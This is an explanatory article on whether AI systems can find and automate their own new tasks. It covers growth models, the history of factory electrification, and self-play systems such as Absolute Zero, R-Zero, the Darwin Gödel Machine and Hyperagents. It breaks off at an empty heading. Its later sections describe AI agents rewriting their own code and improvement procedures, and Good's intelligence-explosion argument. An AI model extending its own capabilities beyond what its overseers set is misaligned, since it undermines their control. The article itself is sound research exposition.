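# Auto-automation: can AI systems find and solve their own new tasks, and what would that do to economic growth?

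## What it would mean for AI to find and automate its own new tasks

Auto-automation is the idea that AI systems could find new tasks, work out how to do them and automate them, without human direction. In ordinary automation, people do most of this work. When a company installs software to process invoices, somebody has already noticed how much of the clerks' time invoices take, written down the rules for matching an invoice to an order, and paid for a program that applies them. The program does that job until somebody changes it. A system capable of auto-automation would find the problem itself. From a month of the same office's correspondence, it might detect that one group of customers keeps disputing its bills because the warehouse records quantities in cartons while the price list uses single items, a problem nobody had listed. It would then write a routine to convert the units, test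 it on last year's invoices to see whether it would have prevented the disputes, put it into service and move on to the next problem it finds.

"Auto-automation" is not a standard term. The closest existing phrase is probably "the automation of automation". Slatton's *The Automation of Automation* uses it for an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps) that works out what a business should automate and then automates it. Researchers more often discuss a special case, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

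As long as people have to notice what a machine could do next, the number of people looking limits how fast automation spreads. Growth models disagree sharply about what would happen if AI removed that limit. Their predictions range from a modest gain to income that grows without bound.

### Tasks, automation and new tasks

A task is a unit of work that contributes to a product, a service or a new idea. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the smartphone as an example. Its tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking quality, keeping inventory, and advertising, shipping and selling the finished phone. Craft workers, less skilled workers, a mix of people and computerized equipment, or robots could do the assembly.

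Automation means switching a task from human labor to machines or software. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a firm makes the switch when the machine and the worker cost the same for the same output, so it gains almost nothing right away. The gain comes later, because machines, which improve faster than people, now do the task.

A new task is one that nobody did before. Jones and Tonetti give "repair the computer" and "enter data into a spreadsheet" as examples. The same change can often be described either as a new task or as a new procedure for an old one. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor steered by GPS, and tilling can be treated as one task throughout. Jones and Tonetti build their model this way, with a fixed set of tasks, largely because it is simpler. Under their description, the carton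 routine is only a better procedure for billing customers. The choice of description matters less for auto-automation, where the question is whether anybody had listed the task or procedure before the system acted on it.

Acemoglu and colleagues define new tasks more narrowly, counting only those that people perform. Their examples include the programming, integration and customer service work that recent technologies created. This definition fits the historical record they study, but with auto-automation, machines could perform new tasks from the start.

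### The task loop

It helps to split the work into five steps, which repeat:

1. Finding: detecting a possible task that nobody has listed.
2. Choosing: deciding which of the candidates deserves time and money.
3. Solving: working out a method.
4. Checking: establishing that the method works, with a verifier such as a test suite, a proof checker or an experiment.
5. Putting to use: turning a solution that worked once into a routine that keeps running. Only at this point has anybody, or anything, automated the task.

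Systems that companies and researchers call autonomous mostly cover the middle of this loop. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) sorts office software by who carries out each activity and who directs the process: a person, a set of fixed rules, or an AI agent. Even an agent that does both works towards objectives that somebody has specified. A system described as autonomous may also be more automated in some steps than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes a scale of ten degrees of automation, from full human control to full machine control, and notes that the same system can have full control of one step but only make a suggestion, the fourth degree, in another.

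Figures from AI companies show the same division of labor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, classified the decisions in sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. But high-level supervision includes deciding what is worth doing, so the increase mostly measures progress in solving tasks rather than finding them.

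The phrase "end to end" also needs care, because people may still supply the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety project from April 2026 in which nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings over 800 cumulative hours. They did far better than two human researchers who had spent a week on the task, but people had given the agents the problem. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* says people still contribute research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches are worth the effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says no system yet designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

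No system runs entirely "without human direction", because somebody installed it for a purpose. The instruction might be "convert cartons to items", "reduce billing disputes" or "make this company more profitable", and the broader it is, the more of the task-finding the system does itself. Auto-automation therefore comes in degrees. Slatton's agent falls somewhere in the middle. It picks topics for a client's blog, writes and publishes the posts, and deals with errors that would have stopped an older script, but most of this is handling surprises inside a known job.

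An AI system can also run for a long time without finding new tasks of its own. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that most autonomous tools stop when they finish a task, and contrasts them with a newsletter business in which an algorithm gathers stories, sorts them and mails them to subscribers, while an online form signs up new customers. Such a business could run indefinitely, but nothing in its design would lead it to take up work that its owner had not thought of.

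### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate three claims about AI and work: that AI can do every existing task, that it can do new tasks once people identify them, and that it can find new tasks itself. Only the third is auto-automation, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

The list of tasks people do changes over time. A list from 1950 would have included typing and elevator operation, which software and simple machines now handle, but not spreadsheet work. A machine that did everything on that list would have left much of today's work untouched. The forum writer parrotrobot makes a similar complaint about defining artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by the share of current tasks it can do. Slow, ordinary automation could meet such a definition, and people would not feel that general intelligence had arrived,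 because they would judge by the work they were doing by then. A person may also still be needed after every task on the list is automated. In an example from *full automation is a slippery metric*, software handles nearly all of a chief executive's current duties, but the law still requires a human in the post.

AI systems have become much better at doing new tasks once people name them, which requires generality. Coding agents routinely handle requests that nobody has made in quite that form before, and Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. But people specified all of these tasks. Similarly, a high score on any benchmark, however hard, is evidence that a system can solve problems people selected. Testing whether a system can find its own tasks would require giving it a broad purpose and plenty of material, then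 seeing whether it identified something that mattered and that nobody had listed. The results would be difficult to score because there is no answer key.

A system might also be able to find and automate new tasks in software but be unable to fit a pipe. Auto-automation could therefore become established in a few digital industries well before AI could do every task that people do.

### From Good's last invention to PASTA

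The idea that machines might take over invention dates back to at least the 1950s. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) argued that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that people would then hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell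 them how to keep it under control. Many retellings drop this proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it when quoting the passage.

Good's argument is valid, but it relies heavily on its definition. A machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities is, by definition, better than they are at choosing problems. The syllogism does not separately explain how a machine would gain that ability, or what would happen if a machine were brilliant at solving problems but mediocre at choosing them.

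In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set a more practical threshold, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be several systems, and it need not have every human ability. Karnofsky imagined some AI systems writing papers or designing manufacturing processes, others judging whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" systems allocating the work. In the task loop, the judges would do the checking and the managers the choosing. Some of the resulting ideas would be ways to make more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky argued that computers had not already set off this feedback because they could not do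 everything the loop requires, and there were too few human minds to do the rest quickly.

Two months later, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky described what he considered the weakest point in his own case. AI might automate only 99% of what scientific progress needs, and the missing 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. He replied that full automation might need to cover only a few activities, such as making ever better computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots, rather than the whole economy. He conceded that he had not shown how even those activities could escape every bottleneck.

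### Weak links

An assembly line, a comparison from the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, illustrates the problem. Suppose a phone passes through four stations, each with the same number of workers and each handling 100 phones an hour. Machines take over every station except inspection and run at 10,000 an hour. The line still produces 100 phones an hour, because people inspect every phone at the old speed. If the company retrains the displaced workers and moves them all to inspection, output rises to 400, a fourfold gain even though three of the four stations are a hundred times faster. When a machine takes over inspection too, output jumps to 10,000.

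Inspection is a weak link here, an essential task whose slow progress holds back total output. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what machines do well. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy compares the effect of weak links to a class project in which the teacher lets nobody leave until every student has finished.

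The tightness of the constraint depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and so how far firms shift their mix of tasks when relative costs change. On the phone line it is zero, since extra screens can't replace an inspection. If machine welding became 10% cheaper relative to handwork and firms responded by raising the ratio of machine welding to handwork by about 5%, the elasticity would be about one half. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti point out that even infinite output of some tasks then leaves total output finite, as long as the others stay limited. Above one, firms can make up for the slow task by doing more of the others. Clancy's example is a laboratory where machines analyze data but only people can run experiments. If more analysis and fewer experiments yielded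 just as many discoveries, it would hardly matter that the machines couldn't run experiments.

The task loop has its own weak links. Suppose one pass takes ten days, six to solve the task and four for people to find and choose it, check the result and put it to use. Even an AI system that solved the task instantly would only cut the pass to four days, so faster solving can make the loop at most two and a half times faster.

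Jones and Tonetti note that adding a task can lower output when tasks are complements, because it is one more thing that has to get done. So an AI system would not raise growth just by generating many new tasks. The tasks would have to relieve a weak link, or give people something they value more than the effort it takes.

### Productivity and the 2% benchmark

Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the growth in output that more labor and more capital do not explain. If a factory has the same workers and machines as last year and produces 3% more, its TFP has risen by 3%. Economists calculate TFP growth as a remainder, so it includes the effects of better methods, improvements in quality, and shifts of resources to better uses. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business would have had essentially no TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as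 it was in 1950. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT what share of tasks firms had automated at each date, and they warn that their numbers are likely to change.

The usual measure for the economy as a whole is income per person, which in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. Clancy remarks that electricity, the chemical revolution and the computer are hard to spot on a chart of it. Other countries have grown much faster for a time, with double-digit rates in parts of East Asia, but they were catching up and could adopt methods that already existed elsewhere. The United States has been at or near the technological frontier for most of that century and had less to copy, so its 2% is a fair measure of how fast an economy advances when people have to find the next improvement themselves.

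At that rate income doubles about every 35 years. Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. At 20% a year, income would double in less than four years and grow about as much in ten years as US income has usually grown in ninety.

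## How new tasks were found and automated in the past

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in the United States in 1883, but they did not transform manufacturing until the 1920s. In between, people had to work out what the motor was good for. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to examine why measured productivity growth had almost vanished despite major inventions in computing and other fields. Electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories and 3% of homes had electric light, according to David's figures, which Faster, Please! repeats in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

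### Electric motors and the factory floor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electric motors. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room. The first electric factories kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine with a motor. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms.

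People then noticed further uses one at a time. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, pointed out that factory owners saw electricity only as a way to bring power to the building, when it could also distribute power inside. He proposed giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Two years later S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, offered a South Carolina textile mill 17 ceiling-mounted motors, while his competitors proposed large motors to turn the usual shafts. Paine's design would keep grime out of the air, avoid sparks in a room full of lint and take up no floor space. The mill's owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

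From 1895, engineers at meetings led by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, debated a more radical arrangement called unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors did, because a separate motor has to meet the peak load of its machine, while a shared motor only has to meet the average load of its group. Unit drive used less energy, but energy for driving machines made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a large saving would hardly have reduced the total.

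The main advantage was that machines no longer had to be lined up with the shafts. Owners could place them in the order of the work, run cranes through the space overhead and let in more light. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The companies selling motors had not foreseen this. An engineer at one of them recalled that many factories had bought motors on a promise to cut their coal bills by 20% to 60%, then found other savings that nobody had promised. Installing motors to save coal led customers to discover the greater value of rearranging their factories.

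Devine's dates suggest that finding the new arrangement took less time than spreading it. Spaulding published his idea eight years after the first factory motor, and by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to end up with unit drive. But it became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s. Motors of all kinds supplied 25% of the power for factory machinery in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. In the task loop, finding, solving and checking took about twenty years, and putting the result to use took roughly another twenty.

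Several things held up that last step. Toolmakers still built machines with pulleys for belts, and many factories had no cheap supply of electricity until the utilities expanded in the 1910s. The gains also depended on skilled installation, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering for free. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked, because replacing them was not profitable. Even if somebody had designed the ideal electric factory in 1885, most of these obstacles would have remained. More ingenuity might have produced better machine tools sooner, but it would not have made the old factories wear out any faster.

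David and Wright report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which points to a common cause rather than a few separate inventions, and capital productivity rose more in the industries that electrified more. The labor market had also changed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and these labor market changes together, so the whole increase should not be credited to rearranging factories.

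### New work since 1940

Electrification is a famous case partly because it turned out so well. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compiled a broader record of new work, covering the whole US economy from 1940 to 2018. They used the index of job titles that the Census Bureau uses to classify the occupations people write on their forms. When the Bureau's coders keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index, each with about 35,000 titles, and excluded rewordings. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because "software developer" was already there.

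A title can enter the index long after the work begins. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle", and in 1910 as "Inventor, aeroplane". "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" followed in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010, although people had done both jobs for years. A new title therefore shows that a kind of work has become common, and sometimes that an old activity has become a specialty. This is a looser standard for new work than requiring that nobody did the task before.

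By this measure, roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the index had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. These figures are approximate because the Bureau does not publish the number of workers under each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them. They checked this against the 1940 census, for which workers' own job descriptions survive. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than proportionally.

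To find out where the new titles came from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which describe what it produces, and with task lists from a government dictionary of occupations, which describe what its workers do. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings lie close together, and kept the closest 15% of matches. They counted a patent close to an occupation's output as augmentation, because it could make the output better or more varied, and a patent close to the workers' tasks as automation. For example, they linked a 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails to the output of the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent on automatic mail processing to the tasks of mail handlers. Some patents counted as both.

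Occupations with many augmentation patents usually had many automation patents too, so each kind seems to predict new job titles when considered alone. When both are included in the analysis, only augmentation patents predict new titles. An occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade, while additional automation patents made almost no difference. To test whether the inventions caused the new work, Autor and colleagues traced both kinds of patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier, whose timing nobody could have planned around, and the difference between augmentation and automation remained.

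Some of the new titles in the index, such as "Tattooer", "Conference planner" and "Drama therapist", reflect changes in taste, income and population rather than an invention. Occupations gained new titles faster when demographic change raised demand for what they produced, and more slowly when Chinese imports cut that demand. Automating a task seems to have done little by itself to help people find new work. They found it where a product improved or where customers wanted more of the product.

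This evidence has a large gap when applied to auto-automation. The census counts people, so a new task that a machine performed from the start would never appear in the index. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they had no way to measure them. Their results are also a poor guide to how quickly new work will appear, because the response to augmentation patents was only about half as strong after 1980 as before.

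### How much growth came from automating old tasks

Jones and Tonetti looked instead at tasks that businesses already did in 1950. They asked how many of these tasks machines had since taken over and how this affected productivity. They estimate that machines did 33% of these tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

No statistical agency collects such figures. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring a team of research assistants to comb the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes a report. They first had it list a hundred or more essential tasks in a sector. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today and be something a person could do. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated in various years and averaged the fractions, weighting each task equally. The work is still rough. For example,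 the printed instructions for the motor vehicle industry refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated a task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

Their accounting then splits productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

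The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and other sources of growth, such as better product quality. The machines' lead is how many percentage points faster machines improve than people each year. For US private business since 1950, the equation is about 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Nearly all the growth comes from the second term, 0.35 × 3.6.

The estimate of the baseline depends directly on ChatGPT's answers. Labor-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. But automation raises this measure even if nobody gets better at anything, because it leaves the same workers with fewer tasks to cover. To remove that effect, Jones and Tonetti subtract the automation rate (the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution. With a rate of 1.7% and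 an elasticity of 0.3, the correction is about 2.4 percentage points, which leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year. This baseline is an upper limit, so the machines' lead is at least 3.6 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti next imagine that machines kept improving at their historical pace after 1950 but never took over another task. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvement in those machines would hardly have raised total output. Growth would have depended on the tasks people still did, and at least 87% of the TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. This probably overstates how separate machine improvement is from the automation of new tasks, since people would have put less effort into improving machines that had no new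 uses, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, in percentage points a year except for the last column.

| Elasticity | Automation rate | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead, at least | Share of TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | as estimated | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 | as estimated | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
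| 0.5 | as estimated | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| 0.3 | half the estimate | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Changing the elasticity changes the result, but automation accounts for more than half of growth in all three cases. Halving the automation rate has a much larger effect. The baseline could then account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth, and the machines' lead could be close to zero. Because these figures are limits, this would not prove that automation contributed little, but the method could no longer show that it contributed much. The 87% figure therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation proceeded, and it would not hold if that estimate were twice the true rate.

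The paper's figures have also changed between versions. In February 2026, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed "around half" of past growth to automation. The abstract then said that machine productivity grew at least 5 points faster than labor and other productivity combined, while the March version says at least 3 points faster than labor productivity alone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique from July, discusses a scenario that was not in the March version, so the paper has probably changed again. The conclusion that automation mattered a great deal seems likely to hold, but the exact percentage may change.

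Even a perfect estimate would not measure how hard the tasks were to find. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper, without anyone having to notice the opportunity. The factory owners who attached motors to their old shafts show how much this assumption leaves out. The list of tasks also excludes anything that did not exist in 1950. Jones (2026) mentions the missing part in a companion piece, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computers invert matrices at great speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

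### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Growth stayed near 2% a year as machines took over more of the economy, which is surprising if automation was so valuable. In his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, Clancy explained how this could happen, using a simplified version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose that new technology requires a long list of research tasks, all of them necessary, and that finishing the list at the current pace gives 2% growth. Ideas get harder to find, so each task takes 1% more hours every year. Meanwhile, machines take over 1% of the tasks every year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks.

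With 100 researchers and 100 tasks, each task starts with one person. A year later, machines do one task, and the other 99 have about 1% more people each. But each of those tasks also takes 1% more hours, so research advances no faster than before. After 70 years, machines do half the tasks. Each remaining task has twice as many people but takes twice as many hours, so growth is still 2%. Without automation, research would by then have slowed to half its original speed, and growth would have fallen to 1%. Automation can therefore be essential to growth without making it accelerate, which fits Jones and Tonetti's finding that freezing automation would have eliminated most of the growth since 1950.

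The balance holds only if machines take over 1% of the tasks people still do each year. If they instead took over one of the original 100 tasks every year, research would speed up. After 50 years, each remaining task would have two people and take about 1.6 times as many hours, so research would run a fifth faster than at the start. After 90 years, it would run four times as fast. The historical pattern looks more like the first case. Jones and Tonetti's shares imply that machines took over between 1.6% and 1.9% of the remaining tasks a year in each of the three periods since 1950, although this covers business in general rather than research. But Clancy chose his two rates so that they would cancel out. His example shows that steady automation and steady growth are compatible, but it doesn't explain why the two forces would have stayed in balance for a century.

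Besiroglu thought AI would upset this balance. As machines take over more tasks, he argued, the remaining ones become relatively more expensive, and investors will put money and effort into automating them. Clancy replied that this incentive has always existed. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century, the economy grew much larger, and society spent far more on research and development, yet growth did not speed up. Machines replaced dockworkers and human computers, who moved to other jobs, and growth did not visibly jump.

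Besiroglu answered that people had always had to act on the incentive. Engineers had to design each machine and reorganize each factory around it, and each invention automated only a small part of production while requiring expensive changes elsewhere. He argued that computing power can now replace much of this human ingenuity. A company cannot quickly double the number of talented engineers in the world, but it can buy more chips, and the computing power used to train AI systems had been doubling about every six months. One system trained this way can also handle many tasks with few changes to the processes around it. Clancy pointed out that this enormous increase in computing power had not yet accelerated economic growth, and he expected many small practical obstacles to slow AI down.

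Clancy's historical evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because people did the inventing throughout the period it covers. It shows what happens when the reward for automation rises but the supply of ingenuity grows slowly, and Besiroglu claims that the supply will no longer grow slowly. Electrification lends some support to both views. For its first two decades, the shortage was largely the one Besiroglu has in mind, of people who could see that a motor was more than a substitute for a steam engine and could work out the details. In the next two decades, the idea was widely known, but factory owners were waiting for cheap power, suitable tools and a reason to tear down buildings that still worked. More ingenuity would have shortened the first delay much more than the second. AI may face less of the second kind of delay in office work, where a company can run a new system on the computers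 it already has, than in a factory it would have to rebuild.

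## How AI systems set themselves tasks in training

AI systems already invent tasks for themselves during their own training. Language models learn much of their skill at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make successful attempts more likely. People usually supply the problems, often tens of thousands with known answers. In self-play, the model also writes the problems, so it can find a task, solve it and learn from the result without a person supplying the next one.

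AI systems were generating their own training tasks before today's language models existed. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while the walkers learned to cross them, so that one course could prepare a walker for a harder one. *Enhanced POET* (2020) described the larger aim as a process that produces and solves increasingly varied challenges without limit. In *Voyager* (2023), a language model chose the next task in the video game Minecraft from a description of the player's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures. People had given it the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. A task generator can produce endless tasks that are new and learnable but pointless, such as crossing slightly different hills. *OMNI* (2023) argued that "interesting" and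 "worthwhile" are hard to define, let alone measure, and used language models as a stand-in for human judgment because the models had learned from so much human writing. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) had a model write tasks as code, then had a model judge whether each was interestingly different from the most similar tasks in an archive. This method doesn't require a definition of "interesting", but it relies on the sense of the word that the model has learned from people.

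### Absolute Zero, step by step

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did away with human-written training problems. A single language model plays two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. One round goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. At the very start, the only example is a program that returns its input unchanged.
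2. The proposer writes a short program in the Python language and an input for it.
3. A computer runs the program. It discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the answer key.
4. The solver sees some of the program, input and output, and has to supply the rest.
5. Python checks the solver's answer.
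6. Both roles receive a reward, and the training program updates the model they share.

Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so the input 472 gives 13. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and 472 and has to predict 13. In an abduction task, it gets the program and 13 and has to find an input that produces 13. It could answer 58, because Python only checks that the output is 13. In an induction task, the solver gets a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it wasn't given. The proposer makes induction tasks by reusing an earlier program and writing only the new inputs and the description.

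The proposer doesn't have to solve its own problem, because running the program gives the answer. A model can therefore set problems it can't yet solve reliably and still get a trustworthy answer key.

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of attempts that the solver gets right:

reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1

reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1

If the solver never succeeds, *s* is 0 and the proposer earns nothing, because the solver learns nothing from an impossible task. The reward is also 0 if every attempt succeeds. If one attempt in four succeeds, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The formula favors tasks that the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once, but 0.5 for one it gets right four times. The solver receives 1 for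 a right answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one.

The main experiments started from two versions of Qwen2.5, a model with seven billion weights. The table shows average percentage scores on standard benchmarks before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Coding version | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |

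The largest gains were in mathematics, although every training task was about code. Overall, the coding version scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which had used 57,000 of them. In mathematics, however, it trailed a model trained on 484,000 curated examples, which scored 45.8. Larger models also gained more, with coding versions of three, seven and fourteen billion weights gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

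It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning to invent better tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the general version still reached 45.4, keeping about four-fifths of the seven-point gain. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the coding version. Training only the solver gave 48.0% in mathematics, against 47.7% for the full method, although the full method was about two points better in coding. The solver-only figures come from a single run in each paper, so small differences mean little. But most of the benefit seems to come from practicing on tasks that have reliable answers and that the model could already write, rather than from getting better at writing tasks.

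Some of the gain may also come from ability the model already had but rarely used. After training, the general version scored 46.8, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5.

### Voting on the answer

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the program with a vote. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is:

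reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The Challenger earns the full reward of 1 when five of the Solver's ten answers to a question agree, 0.6 when three agree, and nothing when all ten agree. It loses some of its reward if it writes many similar questions in one batch. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven answers agreed.

The weakness is that the answers can agree and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the voted answers against those of a stronger model, GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The vote was right on 79% of the questions from the first round, 69% from the second and 63% from the third. The voted answers became less accurate as the Challenger got better at writing hard questions. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set of questions but only 47% on the third.

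Test scores rose and then fell. A model with four billion weights started at 42.6% in mathematics and scored 48.1%, 48.4% and 49.1% after the first three rounds, then dropped to 46.5% after the fourth. The smallest model peaked after one round. Larger models improved for more rounds, but none of the three sizes kept improving. The answer key's declining accuracy is a plausible cause, but it can't be the only reason self-play stalls, because loops with an exact verifier also stall.

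### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves the software around a language model without changing the model's weights. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

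The system starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a feature that might help and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test. The archive accepts every new agent that runs and can still edit code, whether or not it raises the score, so a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a better one later. The line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

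The agents' performance rose from 20% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The useful changes were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having another model pick the best. The changes also worked with models the system had not used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The agents also seemed to get better at improving themselves, because progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes instead of letting improved agents make them.

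This agent is closer to auto-automation than Absolute Zero in one respect, because it worked out from its own failures that it should view files by line, without being told to. But the coding problems that determined its score never changed.

People had also written the procedure that turned test records into suggestions, and the agent could not edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. The resulting system improved at coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added memory and performance tracking to its own improvement procedure. What it developed for papers and robots also helped it improve agents that grade olympiad mathematics solutions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants. *Hyperagents* cautions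 that its experiments kept the tasks, tests and language models fixed, and that they do not show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### Do the gains continue?

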